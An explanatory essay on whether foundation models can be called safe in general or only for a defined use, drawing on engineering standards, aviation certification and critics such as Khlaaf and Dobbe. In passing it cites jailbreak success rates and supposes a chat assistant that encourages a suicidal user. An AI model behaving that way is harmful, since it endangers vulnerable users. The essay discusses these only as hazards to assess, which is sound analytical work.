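# Can general safety standards apply to foundation models, or must safety be tied to a defined use?

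## What do engineers mean by "safe", and what makes a foundation model different?

Safety engineers work out how a machine or other system might injure people or damage property, estimate how likely and how serious that harm would be, and change the design until the remaining danger is small enough to accept. They have done this for aircraft, reactors and medical devices for decades, and have put much of what they learned into standards, which are documents that set out what a maker must do, or must be able to show, before a product goes into use.

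Foundation models fit this tradition poorly because developers release them for uses that nobody has listed. A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks; the term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". Engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to call such a model safe in general, or only for a defined use, meaning a stated task, group of users and operating environment. They disagree partly over evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because the two groups use the word "safe" differently.

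### The engineers' vocabulary

An automatic garage door opener uses a motor to pull down a heavy door. If it has no reversing mechanism, it keeps pulling even when a child is underneath. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 1991) reported 46 confirmed deaths of children aged two to 14 between March 1982 and December 1990.

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In a system, it is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a door closing with enough force to trap someone. That hazard is present every time the door closes, but it rarely results in harm. *Risk* combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on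 people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the door opener, these factors are how often children are nearby when the door closes, how often one is in its path, and whether the child can get out in time. These depend as much on the household as on the motor. The same opener would pose a different risk in a warehouse that children never enter.

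No design eliminates all risk, so engineers need a level at which they can stop reducing it. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where *tolerable risk* is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. They advise against using "safe" as a label because readers take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong, so a standard should use the term "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, has a definition that sounds stricter, freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, which no motorised door could meet. In practice, the military standard uses "acceptable risk", the risk that a designated authority is willing to accept without further measures.

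The question therefore includes who sets the level. For garage doors, the US Congress set it with a 1990 law that required makers of residential openers to meet previously voluntary rules against entrapment. The main rule is that a closing door must reverse within two seconds of touching a two-inch-high block on the floor. This is a *safety requirement*, a constraint on the machine that addresses a particular hazard in terms a tester can check.

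CPSC's *Garage Door Operators* page gives a later count of 62 deaths of children under 15 between March 1982 and November 1996. Subtracting the earlier count leaves 16 deaths in the nearly six years after 1990, or fewer than three a year, compared with about five a year before. This estimate is rough because the age bands differ slightly and the later count may include older deaths that were discovered late. It also cannot separate the effect of the rule from other changes. Still, the estimated rate fell while many older openers were presumably in use.

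Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that no public body has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, whereas Congress did so for garage doors. They say AI companies have set their own levels instead.

A *safety case*, in the traditional sense that Khlaaf and West defend, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system doing a particular job in specified surroundings poses no more than an acceptable risk. For the garage door opener, the main claim might be that, on an ordinary house, the probability of it trapping a child is very small. Narrower claims would support this one, each with its own evidence: the door reverses on contact (results of the block test), the mechanism still works years later (the regulator advises testing it monthly), and an adult can free the door by hand if the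 motor jams (the manual release that the rules also require). Writing the argument out helps critics find its weaknesses. For instance, a toddler's wrist is thinner than the two-inch test block, and many owners will never do the monthly test.

### What a system is for, and what it must not cause

An opener that closes the door every time does what its buyer wants, but it will also crush a child in its way. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) bases her criticism of AI safety work on the difference between system requirements and safety requirements. A *system requirement* states the function a system must perform to meet its owners' needs, while a *safety requirement* states what the system must not cause while performing that function.

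Her example is a pair of rules for a self-driving car:

| | What the rule demands |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The car gets into the correct lane for a turn it has to make. |
| Safety requirement | The car does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. |

A car could satisfy the first rule on every journey and still break the second on most of them by cutting across cyclists to reach its lane. The second rule is also an example of a usable safety requirement, since it specifies who is at risk and gives a number. An engineer could write it only because she already knew the system was a car on a public road.

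Making a system more reliable does not necessarily make it safe. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A cheap relief valve may do more good. Experience in aviation offers some support for this point. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They blame the requirements themselves, which had missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not address the hazards of a single faulty sensor.

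AI researchers use "safety" far more broadly than engineers do. Some mean preventing accidents, some mean *alignment* (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values), and some mean keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Bloomfield and Rushby call it an umbrella term in AI for a wide range of harms. Companies use the word broadly too. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 safety-related documents from three generative-AI companies and found that the documents present risk as expansive and urgent, divide responsibility among companies, users and governments, and leave accountability unclear. De, Lima and Zou's own notion of safety is even broader and covers inclusion, equitable access and transparency.

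Khlaaf objects that alignment is a system requirement under this distinction, because it describes what someone wants the system to do, and a system that does what people want can still hurt a bystander. That seems right about alignment as a general aim, but it is less convincing for some of the work developers call alignment. When a company trains a model to refuse help with making a nerve agent, the aim is to stop the model contributing to a particular harm, which looks more like the reversing garage door than the lane change. Engineering also considers deliberate or careless misuse, since ISO/IEC ask standards writers to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse" along with the intended use. But engineers would also expect a stated setting, an estimate of probability, and a tolerable level to compare it with, which such a refusal usually lacks.

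### Models, systems and applications

Training a foundation model produces a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The same weights can be used in several products, as with Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic. The public uses Claude in a chat app, and programmers use it in a tool that edits and runs their code. Other companies pay to access it through a programming interface and build it into their own products, from customer-service desks to legal research.

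Everything around the weights varies: the standing instructions a company gives the model, the tools it can use, the screen the user sees, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the people who check the results. Together with the model, these make up an *AI system*. The *application* is the job the system does for particular people in a particular place.

Suppose a model confidently gives a wrong number. In a chat about a pub quiz, someone loses a point, but in a tool that a nurse uses to check a dose, the error can kill a patient. The weights are the same and so, quite possibly, is the kind of mistake, but only the second system has a serious hazard. The Department of Defense's military standard reflects this by defining a "system" as the equipment, software, people and data needed for "a designated function within a stated environment". A set of weights on a server has neither. *Safety*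 goes further and holds that a machine-learned model by itself cannot be unsafe. Many AI researchers would reject that, arguing that some abilities are dangerous no matter who has the model.

Engineers have long worked with parts that go into many products, such as a motor that might drive a garage door, a gate or a fan. The maker can publish the motor's speed, its pulling force and the temperature at which it fails, and the designer of each product can work from those figures. Machine-learned models have no comparable specification. According to Khlaaf, the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

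Bloomfield and Rushby locate the trouble more exactly, by setting out the traditional process for a critical system in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system is to do there.
3. Look for hazards where the two meet.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it satisfies the safety requirements.
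8. Assemble the whole argument for a decision-maker.

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system based on machine learning, because nobody understands well enough how the model will behave in a given instance. For a foundation model, steps 1 to 5 are difficult as well, because its developer does not know the environment or the job. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications must carry out those first five steps, and that a model's developer should ask which general claims about the model would help those companies most. This is a more modest role for the developer than certifying the model.

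### Two things that "general-purpose safety standard" can mean

Some standards that come up in this debate apply to organisations rather than products. ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. Khlaaf, writing when it was still a draft, grouped it with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and warned against confusing either with a risk assessment. Risk management is the continuing process by which an organisation tracks its risks. A risk assessment is one part of that process, and it examines what could go wrong with a particular system. A maker of garage door openers could hold a quality-management certificate and still sell an opener that fails the block test. The certificate is good evidence that the firm has procedures and follows them, which may well make a good opener more likely, but someone still has to test the opener itself.

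In standards that cover the safety of products and systems, "general-purpose" has two meanings, and the dispute depends on the difference between them.

In the first meaning, the standard is a method that serves many industries, and its users apply it to one system at a time. The leading civilian example is IEC 61508, which covers *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on an electronic or programmable protective system working correctly when needed. IEC (2010) lists the current edition as a basic safety publication, the broadest ISO/IEC type. The next type covers families of products, and the narrowest covers a single product, like the garage door rule. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that more specialised standards for process plants, nuclear power, machinery and cars are related to IEC 61508. The association expects a third edition in early 2027.

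According to the draft scope of that edition, on the British standards body BSI's page for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the document applies to all such systems "irrespective of the application". It does not specify which safety integrity level a given sector needs. This level grades how reliably a protective function must work, and choosing it requires detailed knowledge of the sector. A manufacturer can apply the document to one part of a safety function, but cannot use it to get a final grade for that part alone.

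MIL-STD-882E is general in the same way. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still describes it as a "standard, generic method" for dealing with hazards. But the method requires users to look for hazards in a system's hardware, software and interfaces together with its intended use and operating environment. An analyst who could specify neither the use nor the environment would be stuck at the second of the method's eight stages, before estimating any risk.

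In the second meaning, a general-purpose safety standard would support a finding that a general-purpose model is safe whatever anyone does with it. Engineers have used standards of the first kind for decades, but people disagree about whether one of the second kind exists or could exist. Khlaaf and West say there is no standard way to assess "general" safety, and that attempting it would make the evaluation of risk intractable.

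People on both sides can confuse the two meanings. Anyone who uses IEC 61508 to set a safety target starts with a particular system and its hazards, so citing the standard does not refute Khlaaf and West. But their argument gives no reason to think that general methods cannot apply to AI. Khlaaf recommends basing AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E, provided that the assessor first states what the system is for and where it will run.

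## Why would a safety assessment need a defined use?

Khlaaf and West reject assessments of "general" safety because they consider safety "context-sensitive". Engineers seldom write out the reasoning behind this in full, because in most industries everyone knows what a machine is for. It has seven steps:

1. To call a product safe is to say that its risk is tolerable.
2. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood.
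3. Severity and likelihood both depend on who uses the product, for what, where, and with what safeguards.
4. A foundation model has more uses than anyone can list, and they differ in all these respects.
5. Nobody can therefore estimate one overall risk for the model.
6. The level of risk that people will tolerate also differs from one use to another.
7. Each use therefore needs its own assessment, and the word "safe" can only describe the model in a particular use.

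The opening two steps are the standard definitions. The rest need evidence or argument, and some of them are stronger than others.

### How the setting changes the risk

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move without warning, so its engineers would limit the force it can apply on contact and take particular care over its control software. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. That switch would do little to protect a care home resident who stumbles into the robot's path, and a force limit low enough to protect the resident might leave the robot too weak for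 factory work.

The same is true of software. Khlaaf points out that an automated driving system may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets or in a storm.

Companies have sometimes treated a good record in one setting as proof for another. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was sufficient evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. The case is only a partial example, because some of the difference lay in the subsystem itself rather than its surroundings, but Boeing still presented evidence about one aircraft as if it applied to another.

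A second case from Kroll and colleagues involves machine learning and fits the argument better. American health-care providers used a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The model used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Spending on Black patients is much lower than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model consistently underestimated how much care Black patients needed, although its developers had been worried about bias. The harm came from using a cost forecast to decide who should get extra care. A finance department forecasting spending could have used the same predictions without denying anyone treatment.

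### Safety as a property of a whole system

These examples show that risk varies with use. Nancy Leveson, whose work on system safety lies behind much of this debate, goes further. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she writes that statements about the "safety of the valve" are meaningless unless we know where the valve is. An engineer can measure a valve's *reliability* on a test bench, because reliability is the probability that the valve will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. But nobody can tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe, since that depends on how the valve interacts with everything else. Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives the example of a gun that may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but is unsafe when fired in a crowded shopping mall, even though its reliability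 hasn't changed.

An accident at an English chemical plant shows why Leveson does not think better parts would solve the problem. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had met its specification, so testing each one alone would have found nothing wrong.

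In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's work to AI. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police who use it still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next version. Bias would then return through how the police use the model, which no test of its outputs would cover.

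*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts published in January 2025. The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this describes a model's reliability, and that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It is not sufficient because an accurate face-recognition system can help a malicious government persecute people more efficiently. It is not necessary because flights remain safe even when the weather forecasts airlines rely on are wrong, since crews receive updated measurements and have trained for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

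Kroll and colleagues argue that the people and equipment around a foundation model still affect what happens, even though a single model now does work that once took many separate programs. That range of work might make the model seem more like a whole plant than a valve, but in their view, treating it as one component only hides the many inputs, parts and human decisions that went into it.

### Is the number of uses the real obstacle?

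Khlaaf and Leveson reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Khlaaf argues that the "sheer number of applications" makes the risk of a general model intractable to evaluate. That is a practical reason, and it might weaken as testing gets easier. Leveson's reason is conceptual and would hold even for a valve with only two possible uses, so more testing would not address it.

Safety can be harder to assess without a defined use, even when there are only a few possible uses. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor for cars, on which one of them advised. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to each front wheel and a third to the rear axle, or put motors only at the back. Analysing the motor apart from any particular car meant working through every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual design. The engineers could at least list the arrangements,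 whereas a foundation model's developer cannot list what its customers will build.

But a long list does not by itself make risk impossible to calculate. Motor insurers can price risk without knowing where each customer will drive, because they can average over millions of drivers. A model's developer could try something similar by estimating the model's average harm per query across all its uses.

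An error rate averaged over all queries can hide the risk in a particular use. Suppose a model answers a million queries a day, 1,000 of them from nurses checking drug doses, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong whatever the subject. The model then gives about one wrong dose a day. That is one in a million of all queries, which sounds tolerable, but one in 1,000 of the nurses' queries. The developer could publish the lower figure in good faith, and a hospital that relied on it would underestimate its own risk a thousandfold. The average also depends on the mix of queries, which nobody knows before release and which can change within weeks if a hospital chain signs up.

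Instead of using the average, the developer could call the model safe only if its most dangerous use would be safe. Almost nothing useful would pass this test, since a customer can always connect the model to something more hazardous. Even a kitchen knife would fail. Since averages mislead the people who face the most risk, the problems with both methods seem a better reason for assessing each use separately than the length of the list.

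A probability means little without a defined use, as one of Khlaaf's own examples shows. To explain the difference between a hazard and a risk, Khlaaf uses a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", which she defines as between one in 1,000 and one in ten. She does not specify whether that is per answer, per user or per year, or what anyone does with the text. The example is only an informal illustration, but an assessor could not act on the number without those details.

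Some people argue for a defined use without relying on probability. Dobbe, for example, follows Leveson in doubting that probabilities are the best way to understand safety. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if surrounding conditions are at their worst, and asks engineers to write constraints that keep the system out of that state. For the chemical reactor, one constraint is that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst goes in. This method avoids estimating likelihoods, but it still requires a defined use, because engineers could not have written that constraint if they knew only that a computer would control valves.

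### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

Even when an assessor has a sound estimate of the risk from one use, someone must still decide whether that risk is too high. Khlaaf and West take their account of this decision from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and who helped found the numerical analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate how much harm a technology will do, and society, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept that much harm. He thought that letting experts make that decision was a mark of autocracy.

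The decision is hard to make once for all uses, because people do not simply add up harms. Starr described a way of valuing risk in which each further day of disability for the same person counts for more than the one before. By that measure, a chat product that left 365 users unfit for work for one day would be easier to tolerate than a clinical tool that disabled one patient for a year, although the total number of days is the same. Starr also distinguished risks that people choose to run from those that others impose on them. Someone who asks a chatbot for rock climbing advice has chosen a risk in a way that a patient whose hospital has quietly adopted the same model has not.

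Starr's proposals for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and West quote, show how wide the choice can be:

| | Deaths per person per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 10⁻⁴, or 100 a year in a population of one million | The risks of routine living that people normally accept |
| Lower design target | 10⁻⁸ | About a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards |

The quotation also gives the lower target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but that is 10⁻⁷, not 10⁻⁸. The comparison with natural hazards would fit 10⁻⁸ if such hazards kill at least one person in a million each year. In a country of 50 million people, all equally exposed, the upper bound would allow 5,000 deaths a year. The lower target would allow five a year if it is 10⁻⁷, or one every two years if it is 10⁻⁸. An engineer can calculate where a given reactor falls in this range, but not where a government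 should set the limit.

Khlaaf and West use this history to argue that AI companies should not set their own limits. Their argument is reasonable, but the history supports it less clearly than they suggest. The figures they quote as a precedent came from Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked largely by inferring from accident statistics what risks the public already tolerated, which is quite different from public deliberation. They could answer that Starr only recommended the figures and left others to adopt them, whereas an AI company that sets its own threshold also decides when it has met it.

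The nuclear figures also weaken the claim that tolerable risk has to be set separately for every use. Starr's two reference points, everyday risks and natural hazards, are not specific to reactors. A legislature could set one limit on the yearly risk of death that any AI product may pose to a person, whether the product is used in a hospital, a car or a chat app, though it would probably want stricter limits for some uses. This part of the argument is therefore weaker than the part about severity and likelihood. An assessor would still need to know a product's use to determine whether it stayed below the limit.

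Khlaaf and West reject the popular shortcut of accepting an AI system if it does at least as well as the average human. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that differ from human errors and are harder to predict, so an equal error rate does not mean an equal risk. Their argument is strongest for military systems, which are their subject. For a clinic whose only alternative to an AI system is an overworked nurse, the nurse's error rate seems at least relevant, provided that the assessor also compares how bad the errors are and how often somebody catches them.

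### Is a model without a stated use unsafe?

Some advocates of defined use argue that if nobody can call a model safe in general, the model is unsafe unless the developer releasing it states what people can safely use it for, shows that it has passed a relevant standard, and tells people not to use it for anything else. They compare this with a metal rod, which a supplier can test and rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range.

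Critics have used the same rod example against them. If the standard vanished, the rod would be just as strong, but a sensible engineer would change their mind about whether to build it into a car. The critics also argue that people need some idea of safety before they can write a standard, because otherwise they couldn't tell a good standard from a bad one. And a machine likely to kill most life on Earth would be unsafe even if no one had written a specification for it.

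These objections seem right about the word "unsafe". They do not rule out the more modest position that a developer has no grounds for claiming its model is safe if it cannot say what would count as a dangerous failure. Defenders of the harsher position have partly retreated to this one. It limits what developers may claim and puts the burden of proof on them, but it does not settle how dangerous the model is.

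Dobbe's writing has a similar difficulty. Dobbe describes large language models as "unsafe by design", and later answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe. If it is meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing the plant, it should be equally meaningless to call it unsafe. The remarks make more sense as a prediction that engineers will find it harder to show that a system is safe if it contains software that is very flexible and that nobody fully understands. Dobbe therefore advises considering simpler, specialised models for safety-critical work. An engineer could accept that advice and still judge each system on its own evidence.

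### What can tests show before the use is known?

An engineer choosing a valve still wants the manufacturer's test results. Leveson's argument allows for this, since she treats reliability as measurable in isolation, and Dobbe agrees that researchers can study an AI model's reliability in the same way. Kroll and colleagues go further and consider good results on tests of robustness, bias and the like necessary for responsible design, though not enough on their own to establish safety.

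A foundation model has no specification of the kind a valve has, so a tester has to supply one by choosing a task and a set of inputs. The test then measures how the model performs on that task, for example how often it misreads a handwritten number. That result is useful to anyone whose product involves handwritten numbers, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle a legal contract.

Test results can also justify rejecting a model more easily than approving it. A hospital does not need a full study of its wards to know that a model that misreads one decimal point in 50 should not set doses unattended. But before approving a model that misreads only one in a million, the hospital would still have to find out what happens on the wards when the model makes that mistake.

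McDermid and colleagues suggest how general findings could help assess a particular use. AI researchers have described several broad ways in which models go wrong, including *distributional shift*, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. The assessor must turn that into specific questions. For a self-driving car that learned on French roads and will now drive in Germany, the assessor might ask whether the countries have different signs, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance.

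Engineers already generate such questions with a *hazard and operability study*. They go through a design with a list of prompts, asking what would happen if something were missing, present when it should not be, too large, or of the wrong kind. With a tool that checks doses, they might ask what happens if the model leaves out a dose, adds one that nobody requested, gives ten times too much, or gives the right dose of the wrong drug. McDermid and colleagues regard the link between general model failures and prompts like these as an open research problem, so using the method this way is promising but not yet established.

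They also give an example of a test result that nobody can interpret without knowing how the model will be used. In some evaluations, attempts to *jailbreak* a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) have succeeded tens of times per hundred attempts. Engineers in safety-critical industries may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. Despite the enormous apparent gap, McDermid and colleagues point out that whether the model is far from an acceptable level of risk depends on the context. A successful jailbreak might produce a rude poem in one product but open a valve in another.

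### Is "consumer chat assistant" a defined use?

Many people use foundation models through chat apps that cover almost any topic. A company might argue that "consumer chat assistant" is a use like any other, and that assessing its app for that use is enough.

The phrase "consumer chat assistant" roughly describes the users and their surroundings. The users are members of the public who read the answers on a phone or computer, usually with no professional to check them. But the phrase hardly specifies the task. Khlaaf asks for a separate assessment of each application, and her sample list of 17 areas includes conservation and law. A popular assistant probably receives questions in most of those areas.

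But the company knows a lot about its own product. Dobbe recommends drawing a system's boundary to include the conditions for accidents that its designers have some control over. For a chat app, these include the model's standing instructions, the filters, the minimum age, and whether the assistant can only write text or can also send emails and spend money. The company can describe specific hazards within that boundary, such as the assistant encouraging a user who has said they intend to kill themselves. It can write a safety requirement against this, test the app for it, and use its records after launch to estimate how often such conversations occur.

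Other hazards are much harder to assess. If the assistant gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the company has little idea whether the user is a pharmacist who will notice or a parent who will act on the answer at once. It would have to guess the likelihood of harm or study how people use the app when they are ill. "Consumer chat assistant" is therefore specific enough to assess some named hazards, but too broad for a single verdict on the whole product. The company could assess more by dividing it into narrower uses, such as teenagers asking about diets or adults asking for help with a letter.

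It could also try to narrow the use by forbidding medical questions in its terms. A car crash that Dobbe discusses shows the weakness of this approach. In May 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system contrary to Tesla's guidance. The ISO/IEC rule on reasonably foreseeable misuse supports the same conclusion. If a chat assistant readily answers questions about medicines, an assessor has to count those answers as part of its use, even if its terms forbid such questions.

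## Is it true that no field approves generic products?

Khlaaf and West support their case for a defined use with the example of aviation. In 2023 Khlaaf wrote that aviation authorities approve a particular vehicle design under specific airworthiness requirements, and that no standard approach exists for "generic" vehicle types across all domains. Khlaaf and West repeated this almost word for word in 2025, adding as a reason that the requirements and the accepted risk vary with a vehicle's operating environment.

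In 2023 Khlaaf used the comparison to object to the assumption that engineers must first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. By 2025 it was being used to argue against treating puzzles and other generic tests as evidence about military systems, such as those for command or for finding targets.

Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute, since nobody expects one certificate to cover a vehicle on roads, at sea and in the air. But it is false if it means that no industry approves a product until someone has decided what it will go into. Aviation authorities approve engines separately from aircraft, and several other industries have similar arrangements. These approvals come with conditions that somebody has to check later.

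### What an aircraft's type certificate covers

A *type certificate* is a regulator's approval of a design, which the manufacturer can build many times. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (14 CFR part 21, eCFR) requires the applicant to give the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the design, test reports and calculations. The FAA checks them against the airworthiness rules. For most aircraft, it must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe "for the category in which certification is requested".

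Some aircraft categories define use much more narrowly than others. The restricted category is for special purposes such as drying fruit, spotting fish, skywriting and hauling fuel in Alaska. The transport category, which includes airliners, is far broader. An airliner's type certificate does not depend on which airline will fly it or on what routes. In Khlaaf's example, regulators therefore approve an aircraft for a class of uses, which is looser than the separate assessment of each application that she wants for AI.

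The approval still comes with operating limitations, which are part of the certificate under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section. The flight manual must also give the highest air temperature at which the manufacturer has shown that the engines stay cool enough. An airline planning to use a hotter airport can see from the manual that the manufacturer hasn't shown the cooling to work there.

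Part 21 also has the FAA write *special conditions* when a novel design feature makes the existing rules inadequate. These conditions are intended to give the same level of safety as those rules. This could somewhat encourage AI developers, because the FAA does not have to wait for a new general standard whenever a technology changes. But the FAA writes the conditions for one product, whose design it can examine, and it already knows what level of safety it is trying to match.

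### How the FAA approves an engine before its aircraft

Engines and propellers can have their own type certificates, and the finding about an aircraft's category does not apply to them. An engine has to meet the rules for engines, but the FAA does not have to decide at that stage whether it is safe for carrying passengers or dusting crops. This is much the same distinction that Leveson draws between a valve and the plant around it.

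The FAA's *Aircraft Engine Type Certification Handbook* (1993), which the agency replaced in 2013, calls it desirable for engine makers to allow for every possible installation, but does not require it. Its sample data sheet wording states that engines meet the minimum standards for use in certificated aircraft "provided they are installed, operated, and maintained" as the approved manuals prescribe. This is a *conditional approval*, which holds only if the stated assumptions about a product's use are true.

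Many of the assumptions come from the engine maker's own safety analysis. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007), the maker of a turbine engine must analyze the likely consequences of all failures it can reasonably expect. It may assume that the aircraft has the safety devices and procedures of a "typical installation", but it must state those assumptions. In the installation manual, it must include its assumptions about equipment and procedures outside its control, such as the reliability of warning devices and the maintenance checks.

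While the FAA was preparing this rule, Rolls-Royce pointed out that the complete loss of power from one engine, which the rule treats as a minor engine effect, can be much more serious on a single-engine aircraft. The FAA agreed that the installation matters but did not change the rule. It replied that engine certification judges a failure by its effect on the engine, and that aircraft certification considers how the engine is installed. A "minor" rating in an engine's safety analysis is therefore a poor measure of the danger to passengers.

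The aircraft maker has to complete the analysis. The FAA's *Safety Assessment of Powerplant Installations* (2024), which covers airliners and other transport aircraft, says that a finding from the engine's certification might stand without further work only if the aircraft maker at least shows that the finding is relevant to the aircraft rules, that the engine maker's assumptions remain valid, and that the installation does not affect the conclusion. The FAA adds that most cases need a dedicated analysis anyway, and that the engine maker's data are almost always valuable for that analysis.

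It gives the example of a fault that leaves an engine producing high thrust that the crew cannot control. Engineers can anticipate the fault by studying the engine, but they can judge whether the result is acceptable only for a particular installation. An engine that barely passes the engine rules may be unacceptable on an airliner, because the aircraft rules require lower probabilities for some of the same failures. The aircraft rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, which the engine rules do not specifically do. According to the FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*, the FAA office responsible for certifying the aircraft approves the installation.

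Engineers can deal with some dangers largely at the engine stage. The FAA's *General Type Certification Guidelines for Turbine Engines* (2013) explains that the casing around the compressor and turbine must be able to contain the damage if a rotor blade fails. That requirement makes sense on any aircraft, so the engine maker can meet it before a particular aircraft is chosen. The aircraft rules add a second layer of protection by requiring the airframe to withstand the effects if an engine does throw out debris.

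### What happens when an engine gets a new use

An approved engine can still be dangerous in a particular use, as early helicopters showed. Helicopters run their engines at high steady speeds, and in the early days they often pushed them past their limits. The FAA says some piston engines proved "hazardous and unreliable" in helicopters before a special endurance test took effect in May 1953. For engines that have not passed that test or shown equivalent ability, it suggests a lower power rating, with engine speed limited to 90 per cent of the speed used for the original rating. A helicopter engine does the same basic job as an aeroplane engine, turning a shaft, but the different pattern of work made some of them dangerous.

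The rules for long flights by twin-engine airliners go further in tying approval to use. If one engine stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other, and the FAA approves aircraft for routes that keep them within a certain number of minutes of one. This approval belongs to a combination of aircraft and engine. The manufacturers must report on the engines' reliability across the whole world fleet, and give operators the service information needed to keep the average rate of in-flight shutdowns at or below a limit. The limits in eCFR become stricter as the permitted distance grows:

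| Approved flying time from an airport | Highest average rate of in-flight shutdowns |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | One per 20,000 engine-hours, then one per 50,000 once all operators have made the required corrections |
| Up to 180 minutes | One per 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | One per 100,000 engine-hours |

An engine with one shutdown per 60,000 hours would meet the limit for the second group and miss it for the third. The acceptable failure rate depends on where the aircraft will fly, which supports the reason Khlaaf and West added in 2025. A regulator can also use a good record to justify a more demanding use, provided the record comes from the same combination of aircraft and engine and somebody keeps collecting the data.

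### Conditional approval in other industries

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which car it will go into. The standard calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down what it assumes the car will need from the part, such as how quickly a brake controller must react to a fault, and develops the part to meet those requirements. A carmaker using the part must check the assumptions against its own design. If they differ, someone must change the part or the car, or show that the difference does not affect safety.

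IEC 61508 has a similar arrangement for equipment in factories and process plants. A supplier can claim that a component, such as a pressure sensor or a small industrial computer, is a *compliant item*, which means it satisfies stated parts of the standard. The component comes with a *safety manual* that describes what it does, how it can fail and the limits on its use. When a plant's engineers combine the sensor with a controller and a valve, they can rely on the supplier's documents instead of investigating the sensor's design from scratch, but they still have to calculate whether all three together will shut off the flow reliably enough.

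The European railway standard EN 50129 allows a safety case to be built in three layers. For the computer that prevents signallers from sending two trains onto the same piece of track, a *generic product* safety case covers the computer itself, and a *generic application* safety case covers the computer set up to follow, say, one country's signalling rules. A *specific application* safety case covers a particular station, with its actual track layout and signals. Each layer can reuse the one before it, but must either show that the conditions attached to it have been met or pass them on. Any conditions still unmet at the last layer must be dealt with at the station.

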